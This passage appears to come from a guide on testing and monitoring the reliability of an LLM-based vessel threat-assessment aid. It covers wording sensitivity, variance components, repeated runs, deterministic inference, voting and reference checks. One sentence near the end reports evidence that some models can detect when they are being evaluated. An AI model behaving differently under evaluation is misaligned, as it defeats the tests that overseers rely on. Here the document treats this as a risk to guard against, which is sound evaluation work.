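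People who know the job should check that the wordings are equivalent before the test begins, because one bad wording can dominate the results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing of New York University tested models on MMLU with five versions of the instructions, one of which mistakenly didn't ask for the answer as a letter. Many responses to that version hit the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded it, and differences between the other four accounted for 2.7% of the error in the average score. If Messing had kept the fifth version and marked the unfinished responses wrong, the share would have been 70%.

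If real officers would use a wording that leads to unfinished answers, testers should not simply discard it. In that case the unfinished answers are a defect in the aid, and testers should report them separately so that the developers can fix it.

### Running the test

Every wording has to be tested on the same cases. If one wording is used for the first hundred cases and another for the next hundred, the second wording might score lower only because its cases were harder. Each question should start a new conversation, with the settings that operators will have. Shuffling the questions and spreading them over several days also helps keep a busy hour on the server from affecting one wording more than the others.

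Testers need at least two runs of each combination. With only one, they cannot tell whether a wrong answer was caused by the wording or by chance. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes this point about a study in which language models graded other models' responses 350,000 times. At first, the service that carried the requests returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Anand found the problem because the log recorded an identifier for each response. Some reasoning models also returned empty responses because Anand had set the length limit too low. Testers should switch off any such storage, log the identifiers and count the empty responses.

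### Scoring the answers

If the aid chooses from a list such as "threat", "no threat" and "cannot tell", a simple program can score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. The testers should keep the answers as well as the scores, so they can count changes from one wrong answer to another.

Careless scoring can make an aid look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored the open-weight models by the probability each one assigned to the answer options. By this method, the accuracy of one of them, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When another language model compared Gemma 2's actual responses with the answer key, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation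 of about half a percentage point.

A language model used as a grader can introduce its own errors. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the grader may also be sensitive to wording, and that testers should measure this sensitivity rather than assume it is zero. The choice of grader can matter even more. Messing had three models rate the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the graders' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the error in the overall average, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs of everything would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

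A buyer whose aid writes free-text assessments should therefore pay for several graders before paying for more runs. People should also check a sample of the grades, because graders can agree and still be wrong.

### Separating the sources of variation

The testers can then divide the total variance in the scores into four components. The values in the table are invented for an aid that is right 80% of the time.

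| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Some cases are harder than others, however anyone words them | 0.10 |
| Wordings | Some wordings get better answers than others over all cases | 0.002 |
| Case by wording | A wording does better on some cases and worse on others | 0.03 |
| Runs | The same case in the same wording gets different results | 0.028 |

The components add up to 0.16, which is the variance of any score of 0 or 1 that averages 80% (0.8 × 0.2).

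Three answers to the same case in the same wording can differ only because of run-to-run variability, so the average variance within these groups of three gives the run component. The testers then average each group and compare it with the score they would expect from the overall averages for that case and that wording. Part of the discrepancy is left over from run-to-run variability, and the rest is the case-by-wording component. Finally, the testers take the spread of the 200 case averages and the spread of the five wording averages, and subtract what the smaller components contribute to each, which gives the case and wording components. Standard statistical software for mixed-effects models estimates all four components at once.

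The components then determine how uncertain the average is. For N cases, V wordings and R runs:

variance of the mean = cases/N + wordings/V + (case by wording)/(N × V) + runs/(N × V × R)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Messing calls this approach "total evaluation error" and adapts it from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to work out how many questions and human raters an examination needs. Messing's full formula also has terms for temperature and for the models involved, but a buyer can leave these out when testing one aid at a fixed temperature with a program that scores the answers.

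### A worked example

Suppose the testers use 200 cases, one wording and one run, and the aid gets 160 right. The usual formula treats these as 200 independent results and gives a standard error of √(0.16/200), or 0.028, and an interval of 80% ± 5.5 points. The lower end is 74.5%, so the aid seems to clear the 70% threshold.

But the 200 results are not independent, because they all share one wording. If that wording happens to suit the aid, it raises the whole score, and the usual formula makes no allowance for this. The full formula gives

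0.10/200 + 0.002/1 + 0.03/200 + 0.028/200 = 0.00279

The standard error is now 0.053, so the interval is 80% ± 10.4 points. Its lower end is 69.6%, so the test has not shown that the aid is above the threshold. Wording is by far the smallest variance component, but it contributes 72% of the squared standard error because the formula divides it by 1 and every other component by 200.

The next table compares ways to spend more answers.

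| Cases | Wordings | Runs | Total answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 80 ± 10.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 15 | 3,000 | 80 ± 10.1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 80 ± 8.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 3,000 | 80 ± 6.0 |
| 200 | 15 | 1 | 3,000 | 80 ± 5.0 |
| 600 | 5 | 1 | 3,000 | 80 ± 4.7 |

Running the same wording fourteen more times barely narrows the interval, and even an unlimited number of cases would leave it at ± 8.8. Using five wordings with three runs each raises the lower end to 74%, which is above the 70% threshold but still within the interval of 63% to 77% that Wickens and Dixon gave for that threshold. Fifteen wordings with one run each would estimate the average slightly better, but the testers would have to repeat a few hundred combinations of case and wording to find out how many answers change between runs.

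Messing found the same pattern with real answers. On MMLU, asking each question three times in one wording produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls first on more questions and then on more wordings. In another experiment, Messing had language models judge 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. With one judge and one wording, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around a figure specific to that judge and wording.

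A buyer should decide in advance whether the average or the lower end of the interval has to meet the requirement. If the lower end has to be at least 80% correct and the interval is about ± 6 points, the aid needs to average about 86%.

### Why five wordings may be too few

The ± 6.0 depends on the value of 0.002 for wordings, which the testers would have to estimate from five averages. If these averages come from a normal curve, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, or 0.0007 to 0.017. The corresponding intervals for the aid's average range from about ± 5 to ± 12 points, and the wider one includes 70% again. With 20 wordings, the true value would probably be between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimate. Even that range may be too narrow, since in Anand's study the component for differences between 42 systems had an uncertainty of more than 100% of the estimate.

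Testing only five wordings is still much better than testing one. But the testers should print all five averages beside the interval, so that the buyer can see whether one wording accounts for most of the spread.

If the buyer only wants the average, they could get a fair interval with less work by having a different officer word each of the 200 cases. Good and bad wordings would then average out along with the cases, and the variance of the mean would be 0.16/200, as the usual formula assumes. However, this test would not show how well the aid works for any one officer.

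### What individual operators would get

The wording component also shows how much the aid's reliability differs between operators. Its square root is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. If each officer keeps to one wording and the officers' accuracy rates follow a normal curve, 95% of them would get correct answers between about 71% and 89% of the time. Roughly one officer in eight would be below 75%, the minimum that the example requirement sets for the worst wording. A larger test would measure this range more precisely but would not narrow it.

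The testers can use the same components to calculate the chance that two results differ, which is twice the variance that can arise between them. This is 2 × 0.028, or 5.6%, for two runs of the same input, and 2 × (0.002 + 0.03 + 0.028), or 12%, for two wordings of the same case. These figures count only changes between right and wrong. If the answers themselves change about as often as the scores, this aid meets both example limits on changed answers (10% between runs and 15% between wordings), even though it fails some of the officers.

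A fair summary for the buyer would be that the aid was right 80% of the time (95% interval 74% to 86%), that individual officers can expect anything from about 71% to 89%, and that rewording a question changes whether the answer is right in about one case in eight. The average alone would not show the last two facts. NIST's summary describes a real example with two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models tended to get the same result each time they answered a given word problem about a small table of data, but they were less consistent on questions about whether an argument was logically valid.

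The testers should also list the cases on which the result changed, since these may have something in common, but they should not draw firm conclusions from any single case. If the aid gets a case right in 9 of its 15 answers, its true rate of correct answers on that case could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The uncertainty is even greater because the 15 answers come from only five wordings.

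### The tested cases or all future cases

The width of the interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the buyer wants to estimate. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the whole population of similar questions). An interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider, because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

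The same distinction applies to wordings. In the example, the 3,000 answers from 200 cases, five wordings and three runs support four different intervals:

| What the 80% should describe | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| These 200 cases in these five wordings | ± 0.6 |
| These 200 cases in any wording | ± 4.1 |
| Any case in these five wordings | ± 4.6 |
| Any case in any wording | ± 6.0 |

The third row suits an aid whose operators choose their question from a menu of five. An officer who types their own question about a new vessel needs the last row. A supplier could quote ± 0.6 with correct arithmetic, so the buyer should ask what the interval describes.

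Messing notes that several benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and advises readers to treat these intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. One such benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks 17 models on 89 tasks carried out by typing commands. Its published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for every pair.

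Keller and colleagues also show that a more elaborate statistical model can estimate generalized accuracy more precisely than a simple average of the same data. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the questions, such as how their difficulty is distributed. A buyer who receives such an estimate should also ask for the simple average.

### What repeated runs can achieve

Repeating a test is an easy way to address doubts about its score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice website. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two versions of the instructions, and the website's automatic judge marked all 15,840 programs.

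More runs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from chance in the model's answers. If the two sources are problems and runs, the largest possible improvement is

variance with one run / variance with unlimited runs = 1 + runs/problems

where "runs" and "problems" are the two variance components. This ratio had a median of 1.34 across the models and a maximum of 1.71. Since the width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the one that gained most. On average, models passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five runs, so there was little chance variation for repetition to remove.

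Zhou and colleagues also warn against counting every run as a new result. If testers treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results, the interval is only about half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy, but about twice as wide as it should be for accuracy on those 99 problems. The mistake would be worse in the vessel example, where treating all 3,000 answers as independent gives 80 ± 1.4 points instead of 80 ± 6.0.

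They recommend two or three runs, mainly so that testers can estimate the run component at all. More runs make sense when new cases are expensive. In their data, repeating a problem became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as another answer to the same problem, and five runs were best when it cost about 88 times as much. A vessel report with an answer key from several experts could easily cost more than that. But adding wordings also reuses the expensive cases, and in the worked example it narrows the interval far more than adding runs does.

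These limits come from one programming benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Repeating runs would help more at a higher temperature, or on a test with more borderline cases. The nuclear benchmark was probably such a test. At a temperature of 1, all five runs agreed on only 43% of its escalation prompts. The two versions of the instructions differed only in how detailed they were, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points between them.

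Repeated runs are much more useful for choosing between two aids than for measuring one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains that when two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The run-to-run variation in their answers does not cancel, so averaging over runs removes a larger share of the remaining variation. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A buyer comparing two aids should give them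 the same wordings too, although a wording that suits one may not suit the other.

Here too, average scores can stay steady while individual answers change. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models and 10 methods of prompting a model to reason, running each 30 times on six tasks. Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in scores. But about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after accounting for the task, the system, the question and the amount of text the model used. Random changes in answers would probably be part of this unexplained variance.

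### Why researchers disagree about wording

The worked example assumes that wording matters a lot, but published results seem to conflict on whether it does. Messing's figure of 2.7% comes from 200 MMLU questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. In Brittlebench, by contrast, changes to the prompt accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU.

Romanou and colleagues' percentage is a share of the variation in single answers, while Messing's is a share of the error in an average, where much of that variation cancels out. Suppose half the variance in single answers comes from cases and half from the case-by-wording component. For an average over 200 cases and four wordings, the formula divides the first half by 200 and the second by 800, so wording's share of the error falls from 50% to 20%.

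The remaining gap between 20% and 2.7% probably reflects what each researcher changed. Messing varied the instructions but not the questions, and average accuracy under the four wordings stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Brittlebench altered the questions, and its typing errors and stray spaces hurt most models' performance far more than its paraphrases did. It also counted run-to-run variability as an effect of wording. The statistical method makes some difference too, since wording's share rose to 6.1% when Messing repeated the analysis with a statistical model designed for right-or-wrong data.

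Hua and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity results largely from poor scoring. Their results are good evidence that average accuracy can be stable, but they also show that individual answers can still change between right and wrong. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 versions of the instructions. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under every version or wrong under every version. On GPQA-Diamond, this was true of only 52%. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the instructions have minimal impact, but an operator's choice of instructions could determine whether the answer was right on more than a quarter of the questions. The models ran without random sampling, so sampling cannot explain the changes.

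Some larger estimates come from prompts that differ in more than wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt. But the prompts used different strategies for getting ideas from the model, and a person might also respond differently to them.

Both findings can hold in the vessel example. The four MMLU averages suggest a wording component of only about 0.00005, compared with 0.002 in the example. At the lower value, a test with one wording would have an interval of ± 5.7 points instead of ± 10.4. The usual formula would be nearly right, and the choice of wording would barely affect the buyer's average. But if the case-by-wording component were still 0.03, two wordings would still give one right and one wrong answer on almost 12% of cases, so an officer assessing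 a single vessel would be no better off.

Results from MMLU may not apply to threat assessments, because Messing did not test ambiguous tasks that call for open-ended reasoning. He recommends a small pilot study that varies whatever will vary in actual use. For the vessel aid, 30 cases in ten officers' wordings, run twice each, would take only 600 answers. The testers could then use the estimated variance components to decide whether the main test needs more cases, wordings or runs.

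## Reducing the variation and retesting after changes

A pilot study like this also shows which remedy is worth adopting. More exact arithmetic on the server will hardly help if rewording causes most of the changed answers, and most of the changes will remain under a menu of fixed questions if they come from sampling. Any remedy changes the aid, so the developers need to retest its reliability afterwards.

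### Fixed question templates

The simplest way to remove differences in wording is to have operators choose questions from a menu instead of typing their own. The watch officer picks "Assess whether this vessel is a threat to the exercise," and the software attaches the report. Every officer who picks that item sends the same question.

Keeping the wording fixed could remove a lot of variation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade texts such as summaries and chatbot replies, using five wordings of the grading instructions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated identical prompts. When they changed the wording, it fell to 0.24 overall and to an average of 0.40 in their breakdown by model. Ten people who graded texts under the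 same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of the wordings may not have been fully equivalent, since human raters scored their equivalence at an average of only 76 out of 100.

The drawback of a shared template is that everyone gets the errors of its wording. In the previous section's worked example, officers' own wordings were right anywhere from about 71% to 89% of the time, and a template could fall at either end of that range. Developers can test several candidates and keep the best, but its score will be partly due to luck, so they should measure its accuracy again on new cases. The candidates may also differ little in accuracy. In three datasets with human scores, Subasic and colleagues found that the best wording differed from one dataset to the next, but its correlation with the human scores was at most 0.02 higher than the default wording's. The choice of template may therefore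 affect which cases an aid gets wrong more than how many.

Templates also limit what an officer can ask. A menu written for single vessels is no use when two vessels seem to be acting together. If the developers add a free-text box for such situations, they need a separate reliability figure for the questions officers type into it.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to zero is easy and removes most of the run-to-run variability. In the grading study, agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt (kappa) was 0.89 at a temperature just above zero and 0.39 at 0.7. Even at the lower setting, repeated judgments matched only 89.8% of the time.

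Hospital researchers found the same kind of residual variation when they used language models to remove patient-identifying details from clinical notes. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on the same notes at temperature zero. The share of identifying details it found still had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points across runs.

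Temperature zero is not always available. Palacios and colleagues could not set it for Claude Opus 4.8 through Amazon's Bedrock service, and the interface they used had no option for fixing a seed. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that some other models run only at their default temperature when their reasoning mode is on. A buyer who requires temperature zero may therefore rule out some of the strongest models. It is safer to limit how many answers may change and let the supplier decide how to meet the limit.

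Where a service accepts a seed, fixing it makes the software draw the same random numbers in every run, which can make a chance result permanent. Suppose the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.55, and the software picks "hostile" whenever the number it draws is below 0.55. With a seed that produces 0.30, the aid always answers "hostile", while with one that produces 0.80 it always answers "not hostile", even though that answer is less probable. Either version would look consistent in a test. At temperature zero, the software would at least pick the more probable answer.

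A fixed seed does not remove the small differences in arithmetic between runs either. If the random draw is 0.549 and a busy server changes the probability of an answer from 0.550 to 0.548, the answer changes.

### Software that gives the same result at any load

Those differences arise because a server's arithmetic depends on how many requests it is processing at once. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

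Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of calculations for each request the same at any load. Thinking Machines released code that does this with its 2025 post, as Willison notes. Later that month, LMSYS announced a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM, a similar program, now offers this option too.

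These modes are slow. Xin and colleagues tested them with two models, each running on four GPUs. Each word fragment took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as usual in SGLang, and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM. An answer that normally takes five seconds would take 8 to 52 seconds. The modes can also slow the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, yet the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why engineers mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

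Newer methods slow the model much less. Detent keeps the fast calculations and holds constant only the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the load. When Xin and colleagues tuned it for each load, generating a word fragment took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each batch fixed, which added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in tests on smaller models. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape for the same purpose. The evidence for all three comes from their developers.

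A buyer who rents a model through a commercial service cannot install any of this software and depends on what the provider offers. For a buyer with their own server, Detent's guarantee covers one combination of hardware, program version and settings, so the buyer must set it up again after an upgrade. The server also stops with an error if an input breaks one of the guarantee's conditions. Some officers would rather have an answer that might vary than no answer, so the buyer should decide which is preferable before the aid goes into use. An aid that runs on its own computer and handles one request at a time may not need the software.

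For most aids, exact arithmetic will prevent far fewer changed answers than setting the temperature to zero or using a template. It is most useful to investigators, who can rerun a disputed assessment after an incident and check that the aid produced it.

### Majority votes

Instead of trying to make every run alike, the software can ask the model several times and report the most common answer. If each run has a probability p of being right, independently of the others, a yes-or-no answer chosen by a majority of five runs is right with probability

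10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five runs are right, respectively. The table shows the result for four kinds of case.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right | Chance that two single runs differ | Chance that two majority votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 67% (two in three) | 79% | 44% | 33% |
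| 55% | 59% | 49.5% | 48% |
| 40% | 32% | 48% | 43% |

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs helps on cases the model gets right more often than not, and hurts on cases it usually gets wrong. It does almost nothing when right and wrong answers are about equally likely. If a single run is right 55% of the time, it would take about 270 runs for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Voting would therefore affect the accuracy of the three 80% aids described earlier very differently. Aid B, which has an 80% chance of being right on every case, would rise to 94% accuracy. Aid C would rise only to 84%, because its answers vary on just 30 of its 100 cases, and Aid A would stay at 80%. Voting would also lower the share of answers that change between attempts, from 32% to 11% for Aid B and from 13% to 10% for Aid C. Aid B would remain just over the 10% limit in the example requirement.

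These calculations assume that the runs vary independently. At temperature zero the runs are nearly identical, so five provide little more information than one. At a higher temperature, the runs still use the same wording, and if that wording makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, a vote will usually pick the wrong answer.

The software can avoid depending on a single wording by asking the question in several wordings and taking the majority answer. Subasic and colleagues tested this with their five versions of the grading instructions. On yes-or-no tasks, the default wording matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so the other wordings added little. On tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of cases had no majority. A decision aid that can answer "threat", "no threat" or "cannot tell" about a vessel might have the same problem, so its developers would need to decide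 what it should report when the votes split two, two and one.

Voting across wordings appeared to bring the models closer to human graders. In one dataset, the correlation with human scores was 0.42 for the default wording, 0.54 for the average of all five wordings, and 0.63 when Subasic and colleagues required more than half the wordings to agree. But requiring a majority leaves some cases without a score, and those are likely to be the difficult ones. When the researchers filled these gaps with averages, the correlation was 0.61 in that dataset but slightly lower than with simple averaging in the other two. They did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the benefit may come from asking more than once.

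Asking five questions also costs about five times as much as asking one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the first answer would match the majority, and asked again only if it predicted a mismatch. They estimated an average of about two questions per case, but this assumes that every first answer matches the majority. On the tasks with more than two scores, only 44% did, and at the error rates they report for the small model, the average would be closer to three.

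Some developers combine answers from different models instead of answers to different wordings. Palacios and colleagues found that a vote across models raised the share of identifying details found from 98.1% to 98.6%, but it cost six times as much and made more unnecessary deletions. The gain was small partly because models make some of the same mistakes, and about a fifth of the errors were details that all four leading models missed.

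Having a second model check the first can add variation. When Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's work, the average quality was no better than with Sonnet alone, but the standard deviation between runs was nine times as large. In some runs Opus restored many of the details Sonnet had deleted, and in others it restored few.

### Training a model for consistency

Developers who can retrain a model may be able to make it less sensitive to wording by giving it groups of equivalent questions and adjusting its parameters whenever the answers differ. This may work by making the model's internal representations of those questions more similar. In Liu and Chu's experiment, forcing the internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together made models less sensitive to wording.

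The effect of consistency training on correctness depends on which answer the developers train toward. If they use the model's own most common answer, training works like a permanent majority vote, so a model that used to get a case right 40% of the time may then get it wrong every time. If they use answers from experts, training can correct mistakes as well as inconsistency, but experts have to write those answers first.

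The training set also needs pairs of questions whose answers should differ. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore a report of engine failure along with the typing errors. Testers should then check the retrained model on wordings from officers who contributed nothing to the training, because consistency on familiar wordings may not extend to new ones. This remedy requires access to the model's parameters or to a provider's retraining service, and it produces a new model version that needs a full test.

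### Consistent answers that are wrong or nearly tied

Getting the same answer each time from the same input does not show whether the answer is correct, because a model that lacks a piece of information lacks it in every run.

In the hospital study, for example, the first prompt listed the 18 categories of identifying detail that US privacy law names. On a set of ten notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84.7% of the details, with almost no variation over five runs. The researchers had not told the model that local abbreviations such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, could help identify a patient. When they added the hospital's own kinds of identifier to the prompt, the model found 98.0%.

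The original answer key hid most of this problem because its writers had overlooked many of the same terms. Scored against that key, the first prompt appeared to find 97.2% of the details in the same ten notes. The true improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Palacios and colleagues chose the notes with the most disputed details and wrote their additions after studying the model's errors in the same collection. Still, running the first prompt another hundred times would not have revealed what was missing.

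A fixed answer can also hide a near-tie. At temperature zero, the officer sees the same confidently worded answer whether the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

Repeated sampling can distinguish the clear case from the near-tie. At a temperature of 1, five runs would all agree 95% of the time for the clear case, but only 7% of the time for the near-tie. An aid could therefore show the answer from temperature zero while sampling a few more answers in the background and recording how they split. Developers who remove all the variation without keeping such a record also remove the evidence that a case was borderline.

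### Freezing the version

The reliability figure applies only to the version the developers tested, so they should record every part of that version, including the hardware, and make only deliberate changes to it.

Variation may not be entirely avoidable with a commercial service. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, lists silent model updates and changes to the provider's software among the reasons identical requests can get different results. Its researchers used fixed model versions where providers offered them, ran the methods they were comparing on the same day, and repeated their work on a model with downloadable parameters. Palacios and colleagues warn that Bedrock can update a model without changing its identifier, so they reported their test dates (30 May to 28 June 2026) and limited their conclusions to that period.

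Changing the model can alter some judgments much more than others. Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1 grade the same 400 texts. Agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.82 on tasks with objective criteria, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. This shows that agreement on factual questions is weak evidence of agreement on questions that call for judgment. The comparison does not show what a silent update does, because these are separately named models.

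A buyer can be sure that a model won't change only if it runs on the buyer's own computers. An unchanged model misses any improvements in later versions, so the buyer will eventually want to replace it and will need a way to decide whether the new version is good enough.

### Official guidance on monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, surveyed this problem through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said that organizations need a baseline for an AI system's performance and "deviation thresholds" that trigger a correction or a review. They said this is difficult because vendors release new versions quickly, answer keys for real cases are often late, expensive or missing, and it is often unclear what to do about an anomaly.

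The report lists as open questions how often to monitor and what the criteria for re-evaluation should be, including how large a deviation should trigger it. The buyer of a decision aid therefore has to set these rules, and should do so before the aid goes into service, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

### A secret set of reference cases

The most practical check is to run a fixed set of cases with known answers through the aid regularly and compare the results with those from the original test. Using the same cases each time makes the comparison much more sensitive. In the worked example, an unchanged aid's score on 200 fixed cases would rarely fall by more than about 3 percentage points between two runs. If the testers drew 200 new cases each time, differences of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance.

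They should count changed results as well as checking the average. The aid in that example switches between right and wrong on 5.6% of cases when someone repeats the same input, so about 11 of 200 results would change even if nothing else had changed. By chance alone, 18 or more would change in about 3% of comparisons, and 22 or more in about 0.2%. A buyer who runs the cases every week could investigate at 18 changes and withdraw the figure at 22. The lower limit would cause one or two false alarms a year, and the higher one about one in ten years. An update like the one described earlier would change about 76 results (38%), but a check of the average alone would show only a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82%.

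Limits like these suit an aid whose run-to-run variability the testers have already measured. If an aid never varies between runs, even a few changed answers would show that something is different. The buyer also needs a stricter limit for the worst errors. If the aid classified a genuine attack correctly in every earlier run and now labels it harmless, that case alone may justify suspending the figure.

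The test cases should stay secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the aid until it passes them, and from anyone who might put them into a model's training data. Testers who send the cases to a commercial service reveal them to the provider, so the contract should forbid the provider from keeping or training on them. Palacios and colleagues worked under such an agreement to protect patients' notes. The cases should also look like ordinary requests, since Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

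A fixed set of test cases won't reflect new conditions. If smugglers adopt new tactics, the aid may fail on this year's vessels while its score on last year's stays the same. Testers should therefore add recent cases once the facts are known, and report those results separately until there is a baseline for them. Meanwhile, as Pan and colleagues suggest, they can track how often the aid declines to answer and how often operators overrule it. A sudden rise in either would be a reason to investigate, although it might only mean that new officers have started work.

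### When to retest and when to withdraw the figure

A scheduled check will not catch a problem until it next runs, so any known change should trigger its own test. The size of the test can depend on what the change could affect. The table gives one possible set of rules for the vessel aid.

| Event | Test | Status of the reliability figure |
|---|---|---|
| No known change | Reference cases every week | Valid unless results pass a limit |
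| New hardware or server software | Reference cases, run several times | Suspended until the results are within the limits |
| New or revised documents | Reference cases, plus new cases that depend on those documents | Suspended for questions that could draw on them |
| New instructions or question templates | Full test of every question they could affect | Withdrawn for those questions |
| New model version | Full test with all cases and wordings | Withdrawn |

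A change of documents can make an aid's advice wrong even when the model stays the same. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician then follows it. The advice is wrong, although no single component has obviously failed. The same could happen if a vessel aid retrieved both an old and a new version of the rules for an exercise.

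Corrections need testing too. When Palacios and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for the hospital's own identifiers, it found more of them but also deleted more text that the answer key marked as harmless. The share of its deletions marked correct fell from 88.1% to 80.7%, though some of the apparent mistakes were identifiers missing from the key. The same instruction helped several other models find more details, but the share found by MiniMax M2.5 fell by 14 percentage points. So developers who fix an aid's errors on fishing vessels should check that it still recognizes attackers, and retest the fix when they change the model.

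If a result crosses the limit for withdrawal, the testers can repeat the reference cases to find out whether the problem was temporary, but the old figure should stay withdrawn while they do. If the cause was a temporary server fault, the figure can return once the fault is fixed and the results are back to normal. If the results remain outside the limits, the buyer needs a new full test, even if the average has gone up. The officers learned which cases the aid handles well by using the old version, and some of what they learned may now be wrong.

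## Telling operators how far to rely on the aid

Operators who use an aid every day will form their own idea of how reliable it is, even if no one gives them a figure. A notice, a training session or a display beside each answer can make that idea more accurate. The table shows four things a watch officer could learn about a vessel aid that is right 80% of the time on average. The range comes from the worked example of a test, and the other details are invented.

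| Kind of information | Example | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One figure | "The aid is right 80% of the time." | Decide whether to use the aid at all |
| A range | "The aid is right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on how you word your questions." | Plan for the low end, or adopt a wording that did well in the test |
| Figures by type of case or answer | "The aid is right about 93% of cargo ships and 62% of fishing vessels." | Rely on it for some vessels and check the others |
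| Agreement between runs on this case | "Four of five runs answered 'no threat'." | Decide how much checking this vessel needs |

### Experiments on disclosing reliability

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when they were told how reliable it was. Participants had to decide whether a target was a friend or an enemy. The researchers compared no aid, a 67% reliable aid and an 80% reliable aid, and told only some participants about the reliability. Schuler (2024), whose dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation* reviews this research, explains that the aid was always right when it identified a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. The informed participants therefore learned the aid's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are genuine.

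Neyedli and colleagues studied how to show reliability on the display itself. Bryant (2009) summarizes Canadian defence experiments on this question in *Combat Identification (15au)*. People distinguished targets better when a graphic visibly degraded to show lower reliability. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information instead of showing it separately.

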